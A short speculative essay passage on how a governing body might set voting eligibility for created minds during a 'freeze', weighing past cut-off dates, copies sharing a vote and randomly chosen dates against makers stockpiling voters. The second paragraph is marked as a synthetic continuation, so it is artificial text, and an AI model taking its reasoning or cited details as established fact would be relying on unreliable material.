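The hardest term to write concerns minds created during the freeze. If the body admitted every mind that existed on the day of the review, makers would stockpile voters beforehand, but if it admitted only minds older than the original cut-off date, it would probably admit none. The Estonian judges cited European guidance against changing basic electoral rules in the last year before an election. That is normally good practice, but here a year's notice would give makers enough time to create a billion voters.

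The body could give that notice and still use a date in the past. In 2050 it might announce that minds created by the end of 2045 could vote in 2051, with copies sharing a vote. The bookkeeper would qualify, and a million minds made in 2049 would wait for the next review. A patient company could still guess the date and create minds early, so the body might pick the date at random from the previous ten years. That would make stockpiling minds riskier, but whether the bookkeeper could vote would also depend partly on luck.
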